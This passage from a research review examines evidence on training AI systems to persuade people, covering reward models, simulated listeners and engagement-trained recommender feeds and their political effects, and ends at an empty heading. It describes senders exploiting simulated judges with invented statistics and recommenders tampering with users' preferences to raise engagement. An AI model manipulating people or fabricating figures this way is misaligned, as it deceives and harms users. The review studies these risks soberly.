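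### Size, other training and personal data

Developers also improve language models by making them larger and training them on more text, which might make them more persuasive even if no one measures persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 1.59 points, or 1.83 points among open models that had all received the same basic chat training. On these estimates, matching the 2.32 points gained with the reward model would take between 18 and 29 times as much compute.

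The relationship was much less clear among models post-trained by their own developers, with an estimate of 0.32 points per tenfold increase and an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the much larger GPT-4.5. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* also found that extra size helped less and less, though it tested written messages rather than conversations.

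The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than any described above, although the researchers believe both versions were the same size. Their fitted line predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing. OpenAI does not publish the details of its post-training, so nobody outside the company can tell which change made the difference or whether OpenAI measured persuasion. The comparison is good evidence that post-training can have a large effect on persuasiveness, but it does little to show that training on persuasion scores can, since the gain may have been a side effect of making the model more helpful or more talkative.

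Personal information made little difference. The researchers tried giving it to the speaking model, including it in the imitation data and giving it to the reward model. At most, it covered the person's initial opinion and reasons, plus nine details such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method in any experiment gained more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to individual Americans were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Replies in the Zurich experiment also did hardly any better with personal information than without it.

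These results give little support to Wei Dai's worry about arguments tailored to each audience, at least when a system has only a few facts about someone, of the kind people put on a form. None of these experiments tested a system that someone had talked to every day for a year, which would have far more information about that person.

### A study in which preference training added nothing

A newer experiment appears to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that imitation made a model more persuasive, while further training on preferences between arguments did not. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments from a dataset released by Anthropic, and finally applied preference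 optimisation, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups, who read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Three groups read texts from the model at its three stages of training, one read texts from GPT-4, and one read a single neutral sentence on each issue. Everyone gave their opinion immediately before and after each text. The researchers report average changes in opinion but not the range of the scale, so readers can't convert the changes into percentage points.

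| Source of the text | Readers | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after imitation of persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Another way to compare the groups is $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. The gain from imitation was $d=0.30$ ($p=0.006$), and the further gain from preference optimisation was $d=0.03$ ($p=0.807$).

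The two studies used imitation for different purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues started from Llama models that could already hold a persuasive conversation when asked, and trained them to imitate the most successful conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, and they do not appear to have selected the arguments for imitation by how well they had worked. Their model may simply have learned to write a competent argument, which the Llama models could do from the start. Its gain from imitation is therefore hard to treat as evidence about training on measured outcomes.

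Preference optimisation did use measured outcomes. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim and, if their effects differed by more than 2 points, marked the one that had moved its reader's rating further as the winner. The failure of this stage is therefore evidence against premise 3, but it deserves limited weight. Each label seems to depend on one reader per argument, whereas Meta's labels averaged at least 2,000 views per text. The pairs also came from the same dataset that the model had just imitated. With groups of about 175, the study could reliably detect only differences of around $d=0.30$ or more. The 95% confidence interval for preference optimisation runs from about −0.18 to 0.24, so the true gain could be more than half as large as the gain from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues note that they have not shown the effect to be zero.

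GPT-4's result is harder to explain. The model was instructed to persuade and its texts were tailored to each reader, yet they moved opinions no more than a single neutral sentence did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points. Either GPT-4's texts were unusually weak or the experiment that tested them was bad at detecting persuasion. If the experiment was at fault, it could also have missed a gain from preference optimisation. The researchers who tested GPT-4 also did not preregister their study, meaning they did not publicly record their planned analysis in advance.

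### How much data the gains took

The demonstrated gains are modest, and the political ones came from a modest amount of data. At Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about $170,000, less than 0.2% of the $100 million budget she imagined. Hackenburg and colleagues used that data to train a reward model that made a free model, small enough to run on some laptops, about 50% more persuasive. A political party or a medium-sized company could afford this. The same reward model increased the persuasive effect of the leading commercial models of the time by only 0.63 points.

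AdLlama required far more data. Meta used about 5.5 million texts with at least 2,000 views each, for a total of at least 11 billion views. No research group could pay for that, but Meta already had the records because advertisers had paid to show the texts. This gives companies that run large platforms an advantage, although some of their data is public. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Singh and colleagues that searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs in which one tweet had received many more likes than the other. The tweets in each pair had the same author, similar meanings and close dates. The resulting 1.57 million pairs helped train a small model to rewrite posts, and it reportedly outperformed GPT-4. Likes are a weaker measure than a randomized test, because the more popular tweet may just have been posted at a better time.

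Other researchers have applied reinforcement learning to persuasive conversation, but with another language model as the listener, as in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) and *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026).

Meta's experiment and the British one both support premise 3, but in each case the system learned from people only once, whereas Kokotajlo had forecast one that learns constantly. Meta trained AdLlama on old advertisements written by humans and did not feed the results of AdLlama's own texts back into training. Hackenburg and colleagues collected their conversations, trained the reward model and then tested it. Jiang and colleagues propose a step towards constant learning, in which the model would try new kinds of text, and the resulting clicks would be used to train it again. They expect that such a system could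 adapt to new trends and perhaps discover some of its own.

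## Simulated listeners in place of people

The constant learning that Jiang and colleagues propose would need new responses from people after every round of training. Developers outside the big platforms would have to pay for these responses, and faster computers would not shorten the conversations needed to collect them. Some researchers have therefore replaced the person with a second language model, called a simulated listener.

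The simulated listener first rates its agreement with a claim. The model in training, called the sender, then writes an argument, and the listener rates the claim again. The change in the rating is the reward. Each attempt takes seconds and thousands can run at once, so persuasion becomes almost as convenient to train as code. But the score measures only the change in a model's rating, which may differ from the change in a person's.

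### Bayesian persuasion

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, by Zirui Cheng and Jiaxuan You, takes its framework from Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a sender can persuade a listener by choosing what information to reveal, even though the listener knows what the sender wants and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

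Suppose 30 of a dealer's 100 used cars are sound. Customers can't tell which, and will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no further information they buy nothing, and if the dealer tests every car accurately they buy 30. But the dealer could announce a more lenient test that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 faulty ones. A car that passes is 50% likely to be sound, so customers buy all 60, even though they know how lenient the test is.

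The theory has one constraint, which is that the listener's possible beliefs after the message must average out to the belief they started with. Here, 60% of cars end up at a probability of 50% and the rest at zero, which averages to the original 30%. In general, the sender solves

$$\max_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\tau}\left[\hat v(\mu)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\tau}[\mu]=\mu_0$$

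where $\mu_0$ is the starting belief, $\tau$ is the spread of beliefs that the messages produce, and $\hat v(\mu)$ is the sender's payoff when the listener believes $\mu$.

The experiment was much looser than the theory. The senders argued for contentious claims with no agreed answer, for example that seatbelt laws are really about revenue from fines. The dealer's test holds the sender to a rule announced in advance, but nothing in the experiment did. The reward was the rise in the listener's agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

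### A small sender against a larger listener

Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the sender, using about 2,700 claims, some from r/ChangeMyView. The listener was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which stayed fixed. They tried PPO and a similar algorithm, GRPO. They then tested the sender on the same listener and on two it had not trained against, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the average rise in agreement after three exchanges, with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, for comparison.

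| Listener | Small sender before training | After PPO | After GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training nearly doubled the small sender's effect on the Llama listener, bringing it close to the 0.44 points achieved by an untrained Llama more than 20 times the sender's size. Training barely helped when the sender had only one message. The improvement carried over to the other two listeners, so the sender had learned more than how to persuade one particular model. The trained sender still had a much smaller effect than the leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moved the Llama listener by 1.04 points.

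The choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before any training, the small sender moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. The two listeners differ so much that at most one of them can respond about as strongly as people do.

Cheng and You checked whether the simulation was plausible by asking 45 people to read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama listener. Depending on the round, the readers thought the listener's position had shifted in a reasonable direction 77% to 85% of the time. But they were judging how someone else ought to respond, which the forecasting experiments suggest people do badly. Cheng and You did not measure whether the arguments changed the readers' own minds.

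### How well models predict people

A simulated listener could be useful even if its ratings were wrong, as long as it ranked arguments in the right order. The evidence on ranking is fairly encouraging. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured ones, at least as good as human forecasts. GPT-4 also did well on experiments that were not yet public when its training data ended, so it was not just remembering results. *Nature* published a later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in July 2026.

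GPT-4 was similarly accurate in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, report a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

Correlations as high as 0.85 may overstate how useful a model would be in training. The 476 effects came from experiments on many subjects, so some of the correlation could come from GPT-4 recognising which kinds of experiment have large effects. But a sender's reward has to distinguish between arguments for the same claim. Megastudies come closer to testing this, and in a second archive of 15 of them GPT-4's correlations were lower, though about as good as those of pooled experts. In *Predicting Field Experiments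 with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments, but found experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas harder to predict.

Imperfect ranking can still be useful, including for harmful purposes. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes that the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still pick out the most damaging ones from a collection.

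Models are worse at predicting the size of effects. GPT-4's estimates in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real effects, a mistake human forecasters also make, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. A simulated listener that doubled every effect would do little harm in training, because the algorithm compares attempts with each other, but errors that differ between arguments could do more harm.

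Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small commercial models to simulate 59,508 participants, from 62 countries, in an experiment that tested 11 ways to encourage concern about climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary statistical regressions, but their errors in estimating the treatments' effects were about twice as large, at around 9 points out of 100.

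A simulation can come close to people's average answers and still misjudge how much a message changes them. Suppose people average 60 without a message and 62 with it, while the simulation gives 58 and 66. Each simulated average is within 4 points of the real one, but the simulated effect is 8 points and the real effect is 2. Choosing a prompt because it produced realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

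Simulated behaviour was particularly unreliable. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, but the predicted effects on behaviour followed no consistent pattern. The simulated people's actions also matched their beliefs too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in one model's basic simulation, rising to 0.75 with a prompt that asked for more reasoning. A sender trained on simulated donations might therefore learn to change stated attitudes, since the listener's donations would closely follow them. Larger models may do better, but Cheng and You also used a small one as the listener.

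Predicting individuals is harder still. Researchers have tried to build "digital twins", models that use information about particular people to answer as they would. In one study reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers correlated at 0.46 with those of the people they represented. On one question, 99.8% of the twins gave the recommended answer, compared with 71.5% of the people. A newer study, covered in Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026), also found that twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they model.

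A system could still learn to persuade the average person from simulated listeners that predict individuals poorly, but it would struggle to learn to tailor its arguments. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A system trained on listeners that miss interactions would gain little by adapting its argument to the person.

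### Giving the listener human biases

Simulated people also tend to be less varied than real ones and more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree, as Stanford University (2025) reports. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make simulated listeners more varied by using equations from psychology and economics. One of these, Grether's model, can be written for a claim that is either true or false as

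$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

where the strength of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives Bayes' rule. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 25% likely, which is odds of 1 to 3, and hears evidence with a strength of 4. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 57%. With $\beta=0.5$, the listener underreacts and reaches only 40%. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the listener gives too little weight to the original belief.

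Large models such as GPT-5 could roughly follow these rules when instructed to, but small models could not reliably. So the researchers trained small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reporting beliefs close to those the equations gave. This reduced the error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. Senders trained against a mixture of biased listeners changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only against Bayesian listeners, even when the test listener was GPT-5-mini.

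These rewards are easy to verify because a computer can work out the right answer. But they measure whether the simulated listener follows an equation, and people may follow a different one. Better evidence comes from historical trial records from London's Old Bailey, where stronger models using fitted equations matched real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than models told to adopt a persona. Part of that advantage may come from the researchers having estimated the equations' parameters from the verdicts in each court session.

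### Learning what moves the simulator

The main objection to this kind of training is that the simulated listener is itself an unverified judge. It works by reading messages, which is unreliable if premise 1 is right. Its score for an argument is the argument's real effect on people plus an error. Selecting high scores therefore selects for both. If the effects and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the share of any gain that is real is

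$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{effect}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{effect}}^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

If real effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the draft with the highest simulated score yields only a fifth of the apparent gain. With 12 drafts, this choice would seem to add 3.6 points but would actually add about 0.7.

Measurements on people are noisy too, but much of that noise averages out, because one person's bad mood has nothing to do with the next person's. The simulator's error on a given argument is the same every time, so running it more times doesn't average the error out.

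As with a flawed reward model, reinforcement learning would make this problem worse than calculated, because styles of argument that persuade the simulator but not people would become more and more common. Invented statistics may be one example. In a conversation that Cheng and You published, the simulated listener asked for data, DeepSeek-R1 gave a series of precise figures, and the listener then agreed more strongly. Unlike a person, the listener had no way to look up the figures.

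The transfer to Mistral and Qwen is fairly weak evidence against this objection, because language models learn from much of the same text and so probably share many errors about people. Cheng and You cite an earlier study in which models' ratings of persuasiveness correlated poorly with human judgements. Neither Cheng and You nor Cheng, Shen and colleagues tested their trained senders on people. The closest evidence on over-optimisation is still Ye and Benton's experiment with a weak grader.

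### Recalibrating with real people

Developers could guard against this by running occasional experiments on people and correcting the simulator. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated subjects unreliable as replacements for people but useful alongside them in a randomized experiment. One way to combine the two is

$$\text{estimate}=\text{simulated effect}_{\text{large sample}}+\left(\text{human effect}-\text{simulated effect}\right)_{\text{small sample}}$$

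Suppose the large simulation predicts an effect of 8 points. If the small experiment finds 2 points where the simulator predicted 7, the simulator was 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 3. This correction removes the simulator's average error, but measuring that error precisely still requires enough people. Even with unlimited free simulations, the method can reduce the number of people required by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real answers. With the digital twins' correlation of 0.46, that is only 21%. Asking people's opinions beforehand costs very little and usually reduces the number by more.

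Developers can also retrain the simulator on human responses. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, the best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human answers. Li and Ji showed that realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects, so a developer would also have to check the effects.

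Suppose a developer divides training into ten rounds and, after each one, compares the sender with its previous version by testing both on people. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 7,200 conversations, which cost $24,000 by the earlier calculation, so the ten tests would cost $240,000. Paying people to score a million training attempts at the same price per conversation would cost $3.3 million. The tests would also produce 72,000 conversations for retraining the simulator, more than the 56,283 that Hackenburg and colleagues used for their reward model.

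This is affordable, but a gain or loss of half a point in one round could easily go undetected, and detecting changes that small would quadruple the cost. It is also unclear how well the retraining would work. Retraining helped Ye and Benton's weak grader a great deal, but their expert wrote detailed criticism of each story, whereas a participant in a persuasion experiment usually gives only a rating before the conversation and another after it.

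## Recommender systems trained on engagement

Users of large social media platforms react to posts and videos all day, so the platforms have less need for simulated listeners or paid participants. For years, platforms have used these reactions to train recommender systems, the software that decides which items appear in a feed and in what order. Engagement means recorded use of a service, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Researchers have tested whether feeds trained on engagement change users' opinions as well as their habits.

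### Ranking the posts in a feed

X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its main feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the documentation for a May update, X (2026) sets out the steps. The system first collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, then removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network uses the person's past behaviour to predict the probability of 15 different responses to each remaining post. These include liking it, replying, lingering on it and following its author, but also reporting it or blocking the author. The post's score is a weighted sum:

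$$\text{score}=\sum_a w_a\,P(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the predicted probability of response $a$ and $w_a$ is its weight. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, then shows the posts with the highest scores.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a system ranks three posts for one user and counts only likes, which have a weight of 1, and replies.

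| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 2 likes | Score if a reply counts as 20 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 12% | 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| News report | 8% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Political argument | 3% | 2% | 0.07 | 0.43 |

When a reply counts as two likes, the wedding photo ranks first and the political argument last, but at 20 likes the order reverses. The argument moves into first place once a reply is worth more than six likes. An engineer who raised the weight on replies might only have wanted livelier conversations, without meaning to promote politics.

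The weight of 20 is not extreme. After Twitter published its code in 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a readme file that listed weights. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports them. Taken at face value, they meant that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets.

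The platform logs what users do and retrains the model on the logs. Engineers also try out changes, such as new weights, in randomized A/B tests and keep the ones that improve their chosen metrics, even if nobody knows why they work. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes platforms using such tests to find the algorithms that best keep users coming back.

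### Clicks, watch time and replies

A system that ranks videos by the chance of a click will favour misleading titles, because a click counts in full even when the viewer leaves after five seconds. YouTube moved to ranking by watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a model that does this by weighting each click by the time the viewer then spends watching. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for five minutes each. The clicks get a total weight of 100, and the 980 showings without a click get a weight of 1 each. The model learns to predict the resulting odds, 100 to 980 or about 0.10, which is close to the average of 0.1 minutes watched per showing. Misleading titles that attract clicks but little viewing score lower under this system, but the score doesn't measure whether viewers were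 glad they had watched.

Training on logs creates another difficulty, because the logs contain responses only to items that the previous system showed. Chen, Beutel and colleagues described a YouTube recommender in 2019 that used reinforcement learning and corrected for this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system had shown the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new system came to favour the middling items, which combined a fair value with plenty of past exposure. The correction multiplies each logged response by

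$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\beta(a\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that the old system would show item $a$ to user $x$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the new one would. This gives extra weight to items that the old system neglected, and with it the new system found the best item. The engineers then made their improvements one at a time, and each version became the control against which they tested the next on live users.

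A recommender of this kind comes much closer than AdLlama to the constant learning that Kokotajlo forecast, because its recommendations produce the data it is later trained on.

Facebook changed its target in 2018. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) cites the company's January announcement that its News Feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions". Allen thought Twitter's emphasis on replies was very similar. A comment takes more effort than a click, so it may be a better sign that someone cares about a post, but a count of comments includes both congratulations under a wedding photo and insults under a political argument.

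According to a 2021 report that Milli and colleagues cite, TikTok predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. These are all things users do in the app. Platforms also run surveys and offer buttons such as "Do not recommend", but few users respond, so engagement remains the main target.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Milli and colleagues tested how much engagement differs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the second set came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, that choice alone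 can't explain the differences between the sets.

The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers normally vary. Researchers usually consider an effect of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

| Outcome | Difference from the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group in the tweets | +0.24 SD |
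| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's internal tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Yet users only slightly preferred its tweets overall to those in the chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less. Judged by users' satisfaction alone, engagement would have been a tolerable proxy for most topics but a poor one for politics.

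People may enjoy tweets they would rather not admit to enjoying, so survey answers aren't necessarily the truer measure of what they want. Survey answers are also an awkward target for training. When the researchers simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, it contained less anger and hostility. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers could only choose from about 20 tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected, so a platform that could choose from all its posts might do better.

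Changes in feeling were measured right after each tweet. They show that people react to the tweets the ranking shows them, but not whether the reaction lasts through the day.

### Switching the algorithm off

A longer experiment found no such lasting effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the normal feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. People spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggests that the normal algorithm had been holding some of it back. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends.

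After three months, none of this had significantly changed people's views on issues, their feelings about the opposing party or their political knowledge. Two related experiments on Meta's platforms changed the content of the feed more directly. *Opinion dynamics*, a 2025 review of research on how opinions spread, reports that one showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, the other showed them fewer reshared posts, and neither reduced polarized attitudes.

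Meta's ranking had large effects on what people saw and how long they stayed, but researchers looking for political effects didn't find them, so a change in use may not mean a change in opinion. The experiments don't rule out slower effects. Participants had used the algorithm for years, and a few months without it might not undo what it had done. Each experiment also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, while everyone else kept writing for an audience that the algorithm selected. If the ranking encourages people to write angrier posts, as Milli and colleagues think possible, switching it off for one reader doesn't remove those posts.

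### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test one of these possibilities because X let its users choose a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already chosen the chronological feed, so the assignment turned the algorithm on for some people, turned it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they had.

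| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| All attitudes to policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
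| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | −0.00 SD (not significant) | +0.00 SD (not significant) |

Switching on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. For example, people who switched it on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But it did not make them more Republican or more hostile to the other party, and the estimates for both were precise.

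Switching the algorithm off did not measurably change political attitudes, as in the Meta experiment. The group was large enough to make this null result informative. The reported $p$-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD for attitudes overall, which rules out a simple reversal of the 0.12 SD shift.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on. People continue to see posts from these accounts after returning to the chronological feed. The researchers found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had used the algorithm than for those who had not.

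*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) makes this explanation more plausible, because it tested the effect of following particular accounts. The researchers encouraged young American adults to follow five creators matched to their interests, and used quizzes with prizes to make sure some of them watched. The study found that following progressive-minded creators moved participants' policy attitudes to the left. A control group that followed non-political creators helped separate the effect of the content from that of spending more time on social media.

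People who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways that affect how they respond. Those in the study were slightly older and better educated, and used X more. Reweighting the sample to match these characteristics gave similar results, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control over one's feed. The half of the experiment where the effect appeared included only 1,206 people, and the effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

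### Reranking hostile posts

Neither the Meta experiment nor the one on X found an effect on hostility between parties. But both compared whole feeds, which differ in many ways at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved only the posts they suspected of causing hostility. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed, so the study needed no help from X. A language model counted how many of eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, each political post contained. The extension then moved posts with at least four signs up or down the feed.

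Each of the 1,256 American users in the experiment took part for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with no intervention for the first three. Afterwards, they rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that pushing the hostile posts down raised warmth by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while adding more of them lowered it by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). They compare these effects to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The true effects could be much smaller, since both intervals come close to zero.

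The researchers found no significant effect on the number of visits, time spent, likes or reposts. People felt about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while using the reduced feed, but reported no such difference when asked after the experiment about the past week. The hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which complicates the common explanation that platforms spread hostility because it increases engagement. Political posts in general did attract more engagement, however, so a ranking system could still have amplified hostile ones along with the rest.

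### Changing people to raise later engagement

All of these experiments treat a change of opinion as a side effect. Some researchers have asked whether a recommender could come to produce such changes because they raise its own future reward. If the reward covers only the next click, the system can do no better than match the tastes users already have. A longer-term reward is different. Reinforcement learning often adds up rewards over time as

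$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the engagement at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later engagement counts.

Suppose a woman watches gardening videos for 10 minutes a day. If a system keeps showing them for 30 days, it gets 300 minutes. It could instead show her political videos, which she watches for only 5 minutes a day at first. If she becomes absorbed in politics after ten days and then watches for 20 minutes a day, the total is 450 minutes. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), the political videos therefore score higher. If each day counts for 10% less than the day before ($\gamma=0.9$), the totals are about 96 for gardening and 94 for politics, so gardening scores slightly higher. In both cases the system only has to find which sequence of videos gets the higher total, and it needs no concept of her preferences to do that.

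A recommender can increase engagement by changing its users' preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) called this "user tampering" and demonstrated it with simulated users. Carroll and colleagues (2022) also used simulated users to look for ways to estimate and penalise such shifts. Krueger and colleagues (2020) had pointed out that using a short-term reward may not be enough to prevent the problem. For example, two systems might both learn only from immediate clicks, and one might happen to draw people into politics. If engineers compare the two after a month and keep the one with more active users, they may unknowingly select the system that changed people's tastes.

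Training a live system to plan this far ahead is harder than the gardening example suggests. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* describes a recent recommender whose reward covers a whole session of use. Like the YouTube system, it learns from logs that an older system produced, so *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies a correction. Over several steps the correction becomes a product:

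$$\omega=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 30 choices, the weight on that user's history is $2^{30}$, or about a billion. One user's history could then outweigh everyone else's. Engineers can limit the weights, but this introduces other errors. Planning over a session is therefore much easier than learning how to change someone over a month. Engineers who use randomized tests to choose between systems avoid this problem, because they observe the long-term result directly.

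Outside simulation, the experiment on X comes closest to showing that a recommender system changed people's preferences. Seven weeks with the algorithm changed whom people followed, which changed what they would see later. X also lists following an author among the responses its system predicts, though the 2023 system may have worked differently. But people may have followed new accounts because of tastes they already had and had never had the chance to satisfy. The experiment also doesn't show that the changes in opinion caused the rise in engagement, or that X's system had learned to produce those changes in opinion.

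Evidence from YouTube suggests the opposite. Milli and colleagues cite studies that found viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to recommenders with short-term or long-term rewards and then gave everyone the same choice of videos, which would directly test whether their tastes had diverged.

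### From holding attention to pushing an opinion

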